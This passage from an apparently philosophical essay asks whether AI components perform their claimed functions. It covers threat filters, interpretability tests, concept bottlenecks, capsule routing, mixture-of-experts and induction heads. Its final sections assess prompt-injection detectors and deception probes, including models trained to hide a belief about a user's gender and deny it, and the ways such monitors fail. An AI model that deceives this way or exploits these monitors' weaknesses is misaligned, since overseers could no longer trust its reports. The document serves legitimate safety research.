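Adding the two conditions for the threats gives a + b + 2c > 0, and adding the two for the harmless messages gives a + b + 2c ≤ 0. They can't both be true, so no weights will work, however long training lasts. A network with another layer can solve the problem, because one neuron can respond to "dead" without "not" and another to "not" with "safe".

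The school filter's problem may be only its weights. To find out, developers could train the same architecture on better examples, such as pairs of harmless and threatening messages with the same vocabulary. If the new version detects veiled threats, the architecture was capable of the task and the problem was in the old weights. A failure to improve would be less informative, because the new examples might also be poor. It is hard to prove that the input lacks the necessary information, but there is good evidence that it does if people and many different networks all do no better than chance with the same input.

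A function is a phantom without qualification when its target doesn't exist. When the input causes the failure, the function is a phantom if that input is part of what is being sold. A device for reading character from faces, for example, has to work from faces, so adding a questionnaire wouldn't fix it. When the architecture causes the failure, the function may be a phantom for single-layer networks but not for neural networks in general.

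The term "phantom function" fits least well when a filter fails because of bad weights. Retraining produces new weights without changing the old file, so detecting threats can still be a phantom function of that file. But schools may trust the filter partly because other threat detectors have caught real threats, whereas amulets became popular without any of them ever warding off evil. Just calling the filter's function a phantom could also mislead a buyer into thinking the task is hopeless. It is more helpful to say that this version has a defect and that another version might not.

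Raji and colleagues sort failures for a different purpose. They started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, and built their taxonomy from 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly did harm. Besides impossible tasks, they have categories for failures in engineering, failures after deployment and failures of communication. (*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces the taxonomy in its discussion of general-purpose AI.)

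Most of the engineering failures in the study are types of system that work poorly. For example, when Idaho built a formula to set assistance limits for people with disabilities, it had to throw out two-thirds of the records because they contained errors or data that made no sense. The study's failures after deployment include those caused by changed conditions, as when image-recognition models fail under new lighting or with new poses. The study has no category for a single faulty copy or for a prototype that nobody uses, which is understandable because it is about harm from deployed systems.

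Communication failures can accompany any of the five cases, because they concern the declared function. ScaleFactor, a startup, claimed its AI could replace accountants for small businesses, but according to former employees, dozens of human accountants did most of the work. This shows that the company's description was false, but not that software can't do accounting.

Raji and colleagues also warn that claims of impossibility sometimes rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds, so critics may need evidence of more ordinary failures as well. This applies to phantom functions too. A critic who thinks no network can recognise emotions, for example, will be more convincing with error rates than with an argument about what emotions are.

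### The threat filter in numbers

The procedure so far relies on a settled description of F, but for the school filter, two reasonable descriptions lead to opposite verdicts.

Suppose the filter flags 95% of messages that contain a listed word and 2% of messages that don't, whatever the messages mean. At Ashby, an imaginary school, students who make threats are blunt, so 95% of threats contain a listed word, compared with 5% of harmless messages. The true-positive rate is

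$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.9035$$

and the false-positive rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.0665$$

The filter therefore flags 90.35% of threats and 6.65% of harmless messages. At Brook, another imaginary school, the threats are more guarded and the jokes are rougher, so half of the messages of each sort contain a listed word. Both rates are then

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.485$$

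or 48.5%. If p is the share of threats that contain a listed word and q is the share of harmless messages that do, the gap between the two rates is always 0.93 × (p − q). The filter's success thus depends entirely on a difference in vocabulary that the students could remove at any time. If one message in a hundred is a threat, about 12% of the alerts at Ashby concern real threats. At Brook only 1% do, so the staff would find threats just as often by reading the same number of messages at random.

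At Ashby the filter has a system function in Cummins's sense, because its reaction to certain words helps to explain how the school's alerting system works. Threats usually contain those words, so the filter's flags let staff find most threats. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) gives a similar example, the role of a spam filter in managing email. At Brook the filter reacts to the same words, but this doesn't help staff find threats. It may still have some other system function there, such as adding to the counsellor's workload.

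Now suppose the filter's proper function is to reduce the number of threats that students face without an adult knowing. The filter does this at Ashby, as long as someone reads the alerts, so this is not a phantom function, even though the filter can't perform it at Brook. If Brook's students used to write like Ashby's, this is a type that worked and then stopped working when conditions changed.

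Suppose instead that the filter's proper function is to recognise threats, which means telling them apart from harmless messages that contain the same words. The filter can't do this at either school. Among messages with a listed word, it flags 95% of the threats and 95% of the harmless ones, and among messages without one, it flags 2% of each. In that case, recognising threats is a phantom function of this weights file, even at Ashby, where the filter catches nine threats out of ten.

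Manganini gives a comparable example from face recognition. A system that usually labels men with feminine features as women might label one of them correctly, even though its training hardly justified that answer. The filter's correct alerts at Ashby are similar, because it would have sent them even if the messages had been jokes.

Preston's criterion can help us choose between the descriptions by looking for the effect that would make sense of how people use the filter. If Ashby's counsellor uses the alerts to decide which messages to read first and judges each one herself, she needs only a rough sorting, and her use makes sense if the filter reduces the number of threats she misses. If a school automatically suspends any student whose message the filter flags, that use makes sense only if the filter recognises threats. Otherwise the school will eventually suspend a student for a harmless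 message, such as a complaint about homework.

People may choose a description of a filter's task to suit the result. Every filter succeeds if the task is "flagging some messages", and probably every filter fails if it is "catching every threat". A company whose product has just missed a threat may say that it was only ever meant to support the staff. One safeguard is to look at how schools used the filter before the failure, including which checks they had dropped because they had the filter.

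How we describe the filter's function also affects how we should classify its false alerts. Floridi and colleagues say that an artifact "misfunctions" if it does its job but has a harmful side effect that comparable artifacts avoid. For example, one model of oven cooked food well but scorched the floor underneath. They don't count a car's pollution as misfunctioning as long as no comparable alternative avoids it. If the filter's function is to recognise threats, an alert about homework is a failure to perform that function. If its function is to reduce threats, the alert is a side effect, and the filter is misfunctioning only if a comparable filter could catch as many threats without raising it.

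## Testing components inside a network

Anyone can test the school filter from outside by sending it messages and counting the alerts. A part inside a network sends no alerts of its own, so researchers have to measure its activity (the numbers it produces for an input) or change that activity and see what happens to the network's output. These tests can establish a part's system function but not its proper function, which on Preston's account depends on history and use.

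### Ablation, patching and probing

The simplest test is ablation, in which researchers set a part's activity to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measure the change. If a filter catches 80 of 100 threats with a module in place and only 50 without it, the module helps to catch the other 30. This result doesn't show what the module does. A car with a blown fuse may not start, even though the fuse is there to protect a circuit.

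Ablation can also miss a part's contribution when other parts compensate for its removal. Suppose modules A and B both respond to threats, and the filter flags a message if either of them does. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who removed one module at a time would conclude that both were useless. In 2022 Wang and colleagues removed the parts of GPT-2, an early language model, that copied a person's name to the end of a sentence, and other parts took over the copying. Researchers can control for this by removing the suspected modules together, but they can't try every combination, since even 100 modules make 4,950 pairs.

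Activation patching is more specific. Researchers run the network on two inputs, then run it on one of them again with a single part's activity copied from the other. Suppose the filter gives "You're dead" a 90% probability of being a threat and "You're safe" a 10% probability. With one module's activity copied over from "You're dead", the probability for "You're safe" rises to 74%. The module then carries

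$$\frac{0.74 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.8$$

or 80% of the difference between the two messages. But the difference it carries might be the word "dead" and not the threat. To find out, the researchers can copy the activity from "You're not dead", which is harmless but contains the same word. If the probability rises just as much, the module carries the word.

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) criticizes many studies for stopping once they have located a part that affects the output, without explaining how it works. It cites research on where a GPT model stores facts, which found layers that carried factual information. Changing those layers did not reliably change the facts, perhaps because the researchers had misunderstood what the layers do.

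Ablation and patching intervene in the network, whereas probing only reads its activity with a small trained classifier. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains the main weakness of probing with an analogy. If someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond, a good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. A network may similarly contain information that plays no part in producing its output.

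Researchers can control for this error by changing the activity that the probe reads and checking whether the network's output changes to match, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. A probe may also succeed by learning the task on its own. Researchers can check for this by training an identical probe on randomly assigned labels. If that probe scores nearly as well, the original score is weak evidence about the network.

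The same method can find "meaning" in an untrained network, which, like the pond, never learned anything. Random weights still turn different messages into different activity, and a probe can learn to tell those patterns apart. Researchers should therefore repeat the test on the same architecture with random weights. If a probe identifies 85% of threats from a trained network's activity and 82% from an untrained one's, training accounts for at most three percentage points. The same control is useful for heat maps and for the labels researchers give neurons.

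All these tests require someone to decide what counts as a part. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe as a major challenge for the field. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network, though researchers often look for one. They think different divisions may suit different purposes, such as controlling a network's output or detecting deception. Cummins could agree, because on his account a part has a function only relative to an analysis of some capacity. When developers have already named a part, however, that is the part to test.

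### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model works out the values of some named concepts and then calculates its answer from those values alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades the severity of arthritis from concepts such as "bone spurs". Each concept has its own unit in the middle of the network, and the developers train that unit to match people's labels for the concept. The unit's declared function is to encode the concept. A doctor who thinks the model has missed a bone spur can correct the unit's value by hand and get a new grade.

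Developers can train the two stages of the model separately, using the true concept values to train the second stage. They can also train both stages jointly, to reduce a combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{concepts}}$$

The number λ sets how much weight the concepts get in the loss. When λ is small, training can lower the loss by improving the answer, even if the concepts get worse.

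In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested such models by giving them only one concept unit. A single concept gives limited information about how severe someone's arthritis is, so a model that relied only on that concept should make fairly large errors. They used 36,369 knee x-rays and tried ten concepts in turn. They compared the models with a "concept oracle", which predicts the arthritis grade from the concept's true value. The table shows the root mean square error, a measure of how far the predicted grades typically were from the true ones.

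| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Stages trained jointly | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Stages trained separately | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model beat the oracle on every concept. The oracle already had the right value for the concept, so the model's unit must have carried other information about the knee. For one concept, the model's error was 0.44 and the oracle's was 0.80, and adding the other nine units would have lowered the model's error only to 0.42. Compensation can't explain the result, since there was no other unit to compensate.

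Models whose stages were trained separately did about as badly as the oracle, as expected if their units encode only the concept. But they failed a different test, in which Margeloiu and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of birds and made heat maps of the pixels that most affected each unit. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird however the model was trained, and for "leg color" they missed the leg. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers suspected that existing heat maps were badly suited to the job. The labels may also have contributed to the failure. Every bird of a species had the same concept labels, so a unit could get the wing pattern right by recognising the species from its beak.

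Researchers now call the extra information "leakage", and since 2021 they have developed better ways to measure it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. During training, the tumour-grade unit may therefore come to encode information about spread as well. A doctor who then corrected the tumour grade would unknowingly change that information too.

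Their main measure compares what a unit's value reveals about the answer with what the true concept reveals:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here y is the answer, c_i is the true value of concept i, and ĉ_i is the unit's value. H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the concept's true value removes 20% of the uncertainty about the answer and the unit's value removes 35%, the score is 0.15.

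A unit can leak other information even if it always classifies its concept correctly. Suppose any value above 0.5 means that a bone spur is present. If the unit gives 0.9 for severe arthritis with a spur and 0.7 for mild arthritis with one, both classifications are correct, but the rest of the network can use the difference to distinguish severe from mild arthritis. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model whose unit for "young" encoded the name of a basketball team because this helped the model classify people as male.

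Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on pictures of simple shapes, one with a λ of 0.1 and the other with a λ of 0.01. Both had perfect concept accuracy to three decimal places, so checking each unit against its label would not have revealed the difference between them. When the researchers replaced every concept prediction with the true value, the first model did as well as one whose final stage had learned from true concepts. The second did 67 percentage points worse, because the true values lacked the extra information that its final stage relied on.

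Separate training with units that can only be 0 or 1 prevents this kind of leakage by construction. Putting more weight on the concepts also reduces leakage in jointly trained models, though Parisini and colleagues found that leakage never reached zero. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) proposes adding a term to the loss that penalises a unit for carrying any information beyond its concept.

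A low leakage score can mean that a network's answer doesn't depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, in one training run each, and their average scores ranged from 0.0017 to 0.1084. The design with the lowest score predicted its answer from the image rather than from its concepts, even though people could read the concepts from its concept units.

Not everyone thinks leakage is a defect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a model to identify birds with 22 concept units and 500 extra units that had no assigned meaning. He also added a term to the loss that rewarded right answers when all 22 concepts had their true values. The model identified 73.3%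 of the birds, while a model without leakage identified 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and people could still improve the leaky model's answers by correcting its concept predictions.

He also checked whether the two models used the concepts in the same way. For each species, he listed the five units with the largest weights in each model's final stage. On average, the two lists shared 4.31 units. The lists from two separately trained models without leakage shared 4.45, which is not significantly more. Without the extra term in the loss, the overlap was only 2.01.

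This result supports models that can carry extra information outside the named units. It is less reassuring about the x-ray model, where a single unit named after a concept carried information about something else. The two sides also partly disagree about what the units are for. Some leakage is harmless if a unit is meant to let a doctor correct the model, but any leakage is a failure if the unit is meant to show the doctor everything the answer depends on.

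The sorting procedure starts with how a component is used, and there is little evidence about that because these studies cover research models, not hospitals that rely on them. Researchers do keep building models of this type because they want units that encode concepts, which might be enough to make encoding concepts the type's proper function on Preston's account. If so, the function isn't a phantom, because separately trained units with values of 0 or 1 can perform it. Jointly trained units perform it poorly because, although they usually predict their concept well, they also carry other information. Changing the training can fix much of this problem.

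### Capsule routing

Capsule networks were designed to recognise objects by their parts. A capsule is a group of neurons whose activity forms a vector, a list of numbers with a length and a direction. The length represents the probability that an object or part is in the picture, and the direction represents properties such as its position and size. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton published the best-known design, CapsNet, in 2017.

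The component that matters here is the routing algorithm, which connects parts to wholes. Suppose a lower layer has a capsule for noses, and the next layer has one for faces and one for houses. The algorithm works in four steps:

1. The nose capsule produces a "vote" for each higher capsule, a prediction of what that capsule's vector should be.
2. The algorithm adds up the votes from all the lower capsules, giving each vote a weight. At first, the nose's weights might be 50% for the face and 50% for the house.
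3. It compares each vote with the total. If the nose's vote for the face agrees with the votes from the eyes and mouth, the nose's score for the face goes up.
4. It turns the scores into new weights and repeats the process.

The weight between lower capsule i and higher capsule j is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}}$$

where b_ij is the current score for that pair and the sum covers all the higher capsules. If the nose's score is 2 for the face and 0 for the house, the weights become 88% and 12%. The routing algorithm's declared function is to build a "parse tree" for each picture in this way, showing which parts belong to which wholes.

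Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested whether it does. They trained 121 architectures on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Their main results come from ten networks with five capsule layers, trained until they recognised 99.2% of the digits.

If routing builds a parse tree, the connections between capsules should change with the picture. Mitterreiter and colleagues scored each capsule on how much its connections changed. A capsule scored zero if its connections were the same for every picture. The maximum score was the number of capsules available in the next layer, for a capsule that connected to just one of them per picture and used them all equally often across pictures. The average scores in the second and third layers were only 1.72 and 1.79, and the researchers conclude that the routing there is almost fixed in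 advance. Routing varied more just before the final layer, which they attribute to the labels on the training pictures.

The capsules didn't behave like detectors of parts either. Those in the first layer were active for every picture, so their activity didn't show whether a part was present. Shifting or distorting a digit changed the lengths of the vectors, although the same parts were still in the picture. In the fourth layer, 63% of the capsules were "dead", meaning they stayed close to zero for every picture, and in other experiments the figure reached 84%.

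Mitterreiter and colleagues also replaced the routing algorithm with fixed, equal weights, and the resulting networks classified pictures more accurately. As in an ablation, compensation could affect this result, since the researchers trained the networks without routing from the start and other parts may have learned to do its work. But compensation can't explain why the connections hardly changed when routing was in place. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which routing failed to improve accuracy or made networks less robust to distorted images.

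They explain the dead capsules by the way gradient descent works. In simplified form, let u be a capsule's activity, W a weight on its connection to the next layer, and g the rate at which the loss changes with the capsule's vote. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = g \times u \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = g \times W$$

When either u or W is close to zero, training hardly changes the other. A capsule with both values near zero therefore stays dead. Capsules in the final layer avoid this because the loss applies to them directly.

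People kept describing the algorithm in the old way after 2023. *FedPartWhole* (2024) still says that routing effectively forms a parse tree of the scene, though it adds that capsule networks struggle with more complicated images. *ParseCaps* (2024) calls parsing in deep capsule networks "underexplored". *Modern GLOM* (2026) describes the voting mechanism as buggy and argues that matching every part to every whole is too difficult for gradient descent. It removes the need for routing by giving each part its own copy of the vector for the whole.

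Routing fits the idea of a phantom function better than concept units do. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton's algorithm inspired much further research, and many researchers built it into new networks, partly because they believed it could organise parts into wholes. It had apparently never done so, which makes its history rather like that of the nazar.

Three reasons call for caution about this verdict. Researchers also copied the design because early capsule networks recognised digits well with fewer weights than their rivals, which would explain the copying even if nobody cared about parse trees. Studying an algorithm is a weaker kind of use than relying on one. And the gradient argument explains why capsules die, but doesn't fully explain why the remaining ones connect to nearly the same places every time. Developers might get better results by giving the middle capsules their own labels for noses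 and mouths. If that worked, it would show that the algorithm could build parse trees and that the problem was how people had trained it.

The verdict also applies only to the original algorithm. Mitterreiter and colleagues expect similar problems in other designs that calculate the weights the same way, but they did not test every kind of capsule network. Pictures show real parts and wholes, so building parse trees is not a phantom function of neural networks in general.

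### Experts in language models

A mixture-of-experts layer in a language model has several expert modules and a router that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. This saves computation because the other experts don't run for that token. Mistral's Mixtral model has eight experts in each layer and uses two for each token.

The name "mixture of experts" suggests that one expert handles biology and another handles law. Whether designers intended this depends on the model. According to *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), people commonly justify such models by saying that tokens go to experts in particular domains. The title of the DeepSeekMoE paper includes "Towards Ultimate Expert Specialization", but experts can specialise in things other than subjects. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) examined whether any experts had specialised in fields such as mathematics, biology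 or philosophy, and did not assume that they had.

Mixtral's developers counted which experts received tokens from different kinds of text in the first, middle and last layers. To their surprise, they saw no obvious pattern by topic, except that a collection of mathematics problems had a slightly different distribution. They did find patterns in syntax. In code, for example, the spaces that indent a line always went to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers.

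*Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), a survey, says that Mixtral's experts specialise in language families, in code as opposed to ordinary language, or in inputs of a certain length. This is hard to reconcile with the developers' own account, and it shows that a component can become known for a specialisation that its developers looked for and did not find.

Other models do show some specialisation. *OLMoE* (2024) describes a model with 64 experts in each layer, 8 of which are active at a time. If routing ignored the subject, each expert would receive 12.5% of the tokens from every kind of text, but many received clearly more from some kinds than from others. In the same test, Mixtral's experts stayed close to the 25% expected without specialisation. *OLMoE* suggests, but does not test, that this is because Mistral built Mixtral from an existing model, so its experts probably began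 with similar knowledge.

Studies from 2026 disagree less than their titles suggest. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) examined ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion weights and reports that domain-specific experts exist. *The Illusion of Specialization* argues that models have a "standing committee" of experts that stays the same across domains. A model could have both, with a few experts that help with almost everything and others that work mainly on one subject.

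How finely researchers divide the subjects also matters. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that experts perform narrow tasks, often within one domain. One of OLMoE's experts, for example, responds to citations of patents and legal cases, a much narrower category than law. *RouterInterp* (2026) considers whether a single expert might cover a scattered collection of very small domains. The study repeated Mixtral's analysis on a newer model by comparing each expert's share of a kind of text with that text's overall share. If code makes up 10% of all tokens but 40% of the tokens that reach an expert, the expert's preference for code is 4. Some experts had strong preferences, but the study warns that a few striking examples are weak evidence about the rest.

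An expert may also be the wrong unit to assign a function to. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looked for neurons that mattered for only one domain and found them inside experts that handled several. For every domain, some experts had more than their share of these neurons. Experts may also specialize by language rather than subject. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how two models handled Hebrew and English, and found a measurable preference for one language in 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model but only about a quarter of those in a Nemotron model.

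Most of this evidence comes from counting tokens, which has the same weakness as probing. An expert that receives biology tokens may contribute nothing about biology. The control is to disable the expert and see whether the model gets worse at biology in particular. Some recent studies do intervene on experts or measure their effects. *What Gets Activated* (2026) estimated the experts' causal influence on the output and found that it peaked around the middle layers for every set of tasks tested. Do and colleagues used the experts they had identified to steer models without retraining them and reported better performance, which is some evidence that these experts contribute to the subjects they are associated with.

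Although their name suggests otherwise, Mixtral's experts don't have subject specialisation as a proper function under the sorting procedure. People copy Mixtral because they want its answers with less computation, and they never consult an expert on its own. This use makes sense even if the experts divide the work by syntax, or in a way that no one can describe. Subject specialisation is therefore not a phantom function of the experts either, and they aren't malfunctioning. They have a system function, which is to help predict the next token.

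In other models, developers assign each expert a subject. *Self-MoE* (2024) describes a model with separately trained experts for areas such as knowledge and coding, and its router mostly sent each task to the matching expert. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combined experts called Wiki, Math and Code with a general model, Llama 2. The router sent tokens from one set of mathematics problems mainly to the Math expert, but it sent those from another set, GSM8K, mostly to Code and Llama 2. Mathematics is the Math expert's declared function, but the name only partly predicts which tokens the router sends it. If developers kept copying the expert because they wanted help with mathematics, giving that help could become its proper function. This wouldn't be a phantom function, because the expert already helps with some of the problems.

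### Induction heads

Induction heads perform a task that nobody designed them to perform, whereas many experts don't perform the task their name suggests. Induction heads are attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one place in a text to another. Suppose a story introduces "Counsellor Okafor" and the word "Counsellor" comes up again a page later. A head in an early layer has already marked each word with information about the word before it. The induction head uses these marks to find the word that followed "Counsellor" last time, and raises the probability that "Okafor" will come next.

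Olsson and colleagues described these heads in detail in 2022. Researchers can identify them by giving a model a random string of tokens twice. The model can't have memorised the string from its training data, so if it predicts the second copy well, it must be using the first. When Olsson and colleagues removed the heads from small models, the models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence about larger models was more indirect.

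*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) gives a similar example from image recognition. The InceptionV1 network contains a group of neurons that detects curves, although its designers never included a curve detector. Cammarata and colleagues worked out in 2021 how the group does this, and tested their explanation by building the same algorithm into a new network from scratch. This test is more demanding than ablation because researchers must know how the part works, not just that the network depends on it.

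Induction heads therefore have a system function, although they never had a declared one. On Goldstein and Levinstein's view, copying patterns is also a function that training gave them. On Preston's account, they probably have no proper function of their own, since people ask for language models and not for induction heads. If a damaged file stopped the heads from working in one copy of a model, she could still say that the model, rather than the heads, was malfunctioning.

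## Testing safety classifiers

A safety classifier's function is easier to establish than the function of a part inside a network, because researchers can usually look at the classifier's instructions, advertisements and customers. The classifier is also easier to test if researchers choose the harmless cases well. If none of those cases contains a suspicious word, a filter that reacts only to suspicious words will pass the test.

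### Prompt-injection detectors

A prompt injection is text written to take over a language model, for example by telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Developers can put a small detector in front of the model to block such text. The detector's declared function is to detect injections, and blocking whatever it flags makes sense only if it leaves most harmless text unflagged.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, tested whether such detectors react to words like "ignore" that are common in attacks. They built NotInject, a benchmark of 339 harmless texts containing these words. To find the words, they ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, and picked those that ranked much higher in the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed words that had no real connection with attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless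 sentences with one, two or three of the remaining words (113 of each), and people checked them.

Li and Liu also tested the detectors on attacks and on ordinary harmless text from other benchmarks. The table shows the share of texts that each classifier flagged, calculated from the share of correct answers that Li and Liu report.

| Classifier | Attacks | Ordinary harmless text | NotInject (all harmless) |
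|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| Fmops | 93.5% | 65.4% | 94.4% |
| Deepset | 91.5% | 65.9% | 94.7% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

Meta's PromptGuard flagged a slightly larger share of the NotInject texts than of the attacks. But it also flagged nearly three-quarters of the ordinary harmless texts, so trigger words can't fully explain the results unless many of those texts contained them too. The attacks came from different benchmarks, and some may not have contained the trigger words. A stricter test would compare attacks and harmless texts that contain the same words, like the pairs Astroware AI used to train its classifier.

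Li and Liu describe a score of 50% on NotInject as random guessing, which is misleading because every text in it is harmless. A detector that flags nothing would get 100%. LlamaGuard3 came close to that, but it missed 72% of the attacks. (Its designers built it to find malicious content in general, so missing injections isn't necessarily a failure at its own declared function.)

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) repeated the NotInject test on newer classifiers, most of which also look for harmful content in general. It reports no false positives for its own model, LLaDA-Guard, or for ShieldGemma. Granite flagged 2 of the 113 texts with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three, which suggests that the words influence its verdicts. Qwen3Guard's false positives rose from 0 to 4 and WildGuard's from 1 to 3, which are too few cases to be confident about. All these rates are far below PromptGuard's,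 but they don't show how many injections the newer classifiers catch.

InjecGuard, the last classifier in the table, is the model Li and Liu built to try to fix the problem. After training a first version, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the model flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts with those words, and Li and Liu added them to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The retrained model flagged 12.7% of NotInject texts, down from 35.7%, and caught 77.4% of attacks, up slightly from 76.0%. When they only fine-tuned the biased model on the new data, it still flagged 31.9% of the NotInject texts. A standard method for removing shortcuts reduced that share to 13.3%, but the model then caught only 65.5% of attacks.

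GPT-4o-mini wrote both the NotInject texts and the extra training texts, so InjecGuard may have learned in part to recognise that model's harmless sentences. But this can't explain why it still catches most attacks, and a detector that had only become more lenient would have caught fewer.

Detecting injections is therefore not a phantom function of such detectors in general. InjecGuard uses DeBERTaV3-base, as do ProtectAIv2 and Deepset according to their model names, so the architecture doesn't explain those two detectors' poor results. ProtectAIv2 does detect injections, but poorly. It catches about half of attacks and flags a seventh of ordinary harmless text. The case for a phantom function is strongest for the weights of PromptGuard, Fmops and Deepset, if developers copied those weights because they relied on them to tell attacks from harmless texts with the same words. Even then, we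 would need the stricter test to be sure.

InjecGuard measurably detects attacks, but its usefulness depends on what a developer does with its alerts. If one text in a hundred is an attack, only about 5% of its alerts will be correct. This is good enough to choose texts for a second check, but a developer who blocked everything it flagged would lose a seventh of all harmless text.

### Deception probes

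A deception probe reads a language model's internal activity and labels the model's reply as honest or deceptive. It might catch a lie that isn't apparent from the text. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann questioned such probes early on, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper as evidence that probes can fail when the wording or subject of a statement changes, for instance when it contains a "not".

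The best-known recent probes come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave a language model the same facts with instructions either to be honest or to deceive, and trained a probe to distinguish the model's activity in the two cases. They set a threshold at which the probe would flag 1% of ordinary replies, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*. After they corrected an error in the released code that set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2%.

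Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false. They first tested detectors on prompted lies, asking models trivia questions under 64 instructions to be honest and 64 that encouraged lying. They kept only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral instruction.

They then trained 13 models to hide something. Some assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, one model used the feminine form "allée", but it said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers also asked about things the model had no hidden belief about, such as the user's age or hair colour, where "I don't know" is an honest answer. A probe that only reacts to denials of knowledge will wrongly flag these answers.

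Cooney and colleagues scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies left alone. Random guessing scores 0.5. The median score for Apollo's method fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models. Another probe, which reads a model's activity while it answers the question "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The best detector, a second language model that read the first one's written reasoning, scored 0.82. But the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favoured this detector.

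To find out whether training had caused the drop, they also instructed ordinary models to hide the user's gender. Apollo's method also did little better than chance on these models, so it seems to have failed on this sort of lie whether models were trained or instructed to tell it. The question-based probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused that probe's drop.

The threshold may explain part of the failure. For Apollo's method, the AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked a random lie above a random honest reply three times out of four. A different threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy. Even when the AUC is high, the threshold can greatly change how many cases a probe catches. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified information with an AUC of 0.979 that caught 56.8% of cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%.

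In *AgentDecept*, the deceptive behaviour came from Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activity of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed a record of what Gemini had done. The probe had no access to Gemini's internal activity, so at best it detected something that a reader of the record could notice.

### Deception and its companions

Gupta and colleagues tested two of Apollo's probes on honest replies that resemble deception. In some, the model was sarcastic or played a game of giving wrong answers. In others, it spoke as an alien or a medieval peasant with false beliefs, or translated a deceptive line it had been given. The probes often flagged these replies. Translating a lie isn't lying, so a probe that flags the translation is probably responding to the content or the setting. Gupta and colleagues add that Apollo's researchers had acknowledged that their probes could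 be detecting topics related to deception.

These tests work by separating deception from falsehood, which usually accompanies it:

| | The reply is true | The reply is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The model intends to deceive** | A misleading truth | A lie |
| **The model doesn't intend to deceive** | An ordinary honest answer | Sarcasm, a game, a recital or a mistake |

A test set with only lies and ordinary honest answers can't distinguish a probe for deception from a probe for falsehood, because both should flag only the lies. Researchers can tell them apart by adding honest mistakes and true statements meant to mislead. A probe for deception should flag the misleading statements but not the mistakes, and a probe for falsehood should do the reverse.

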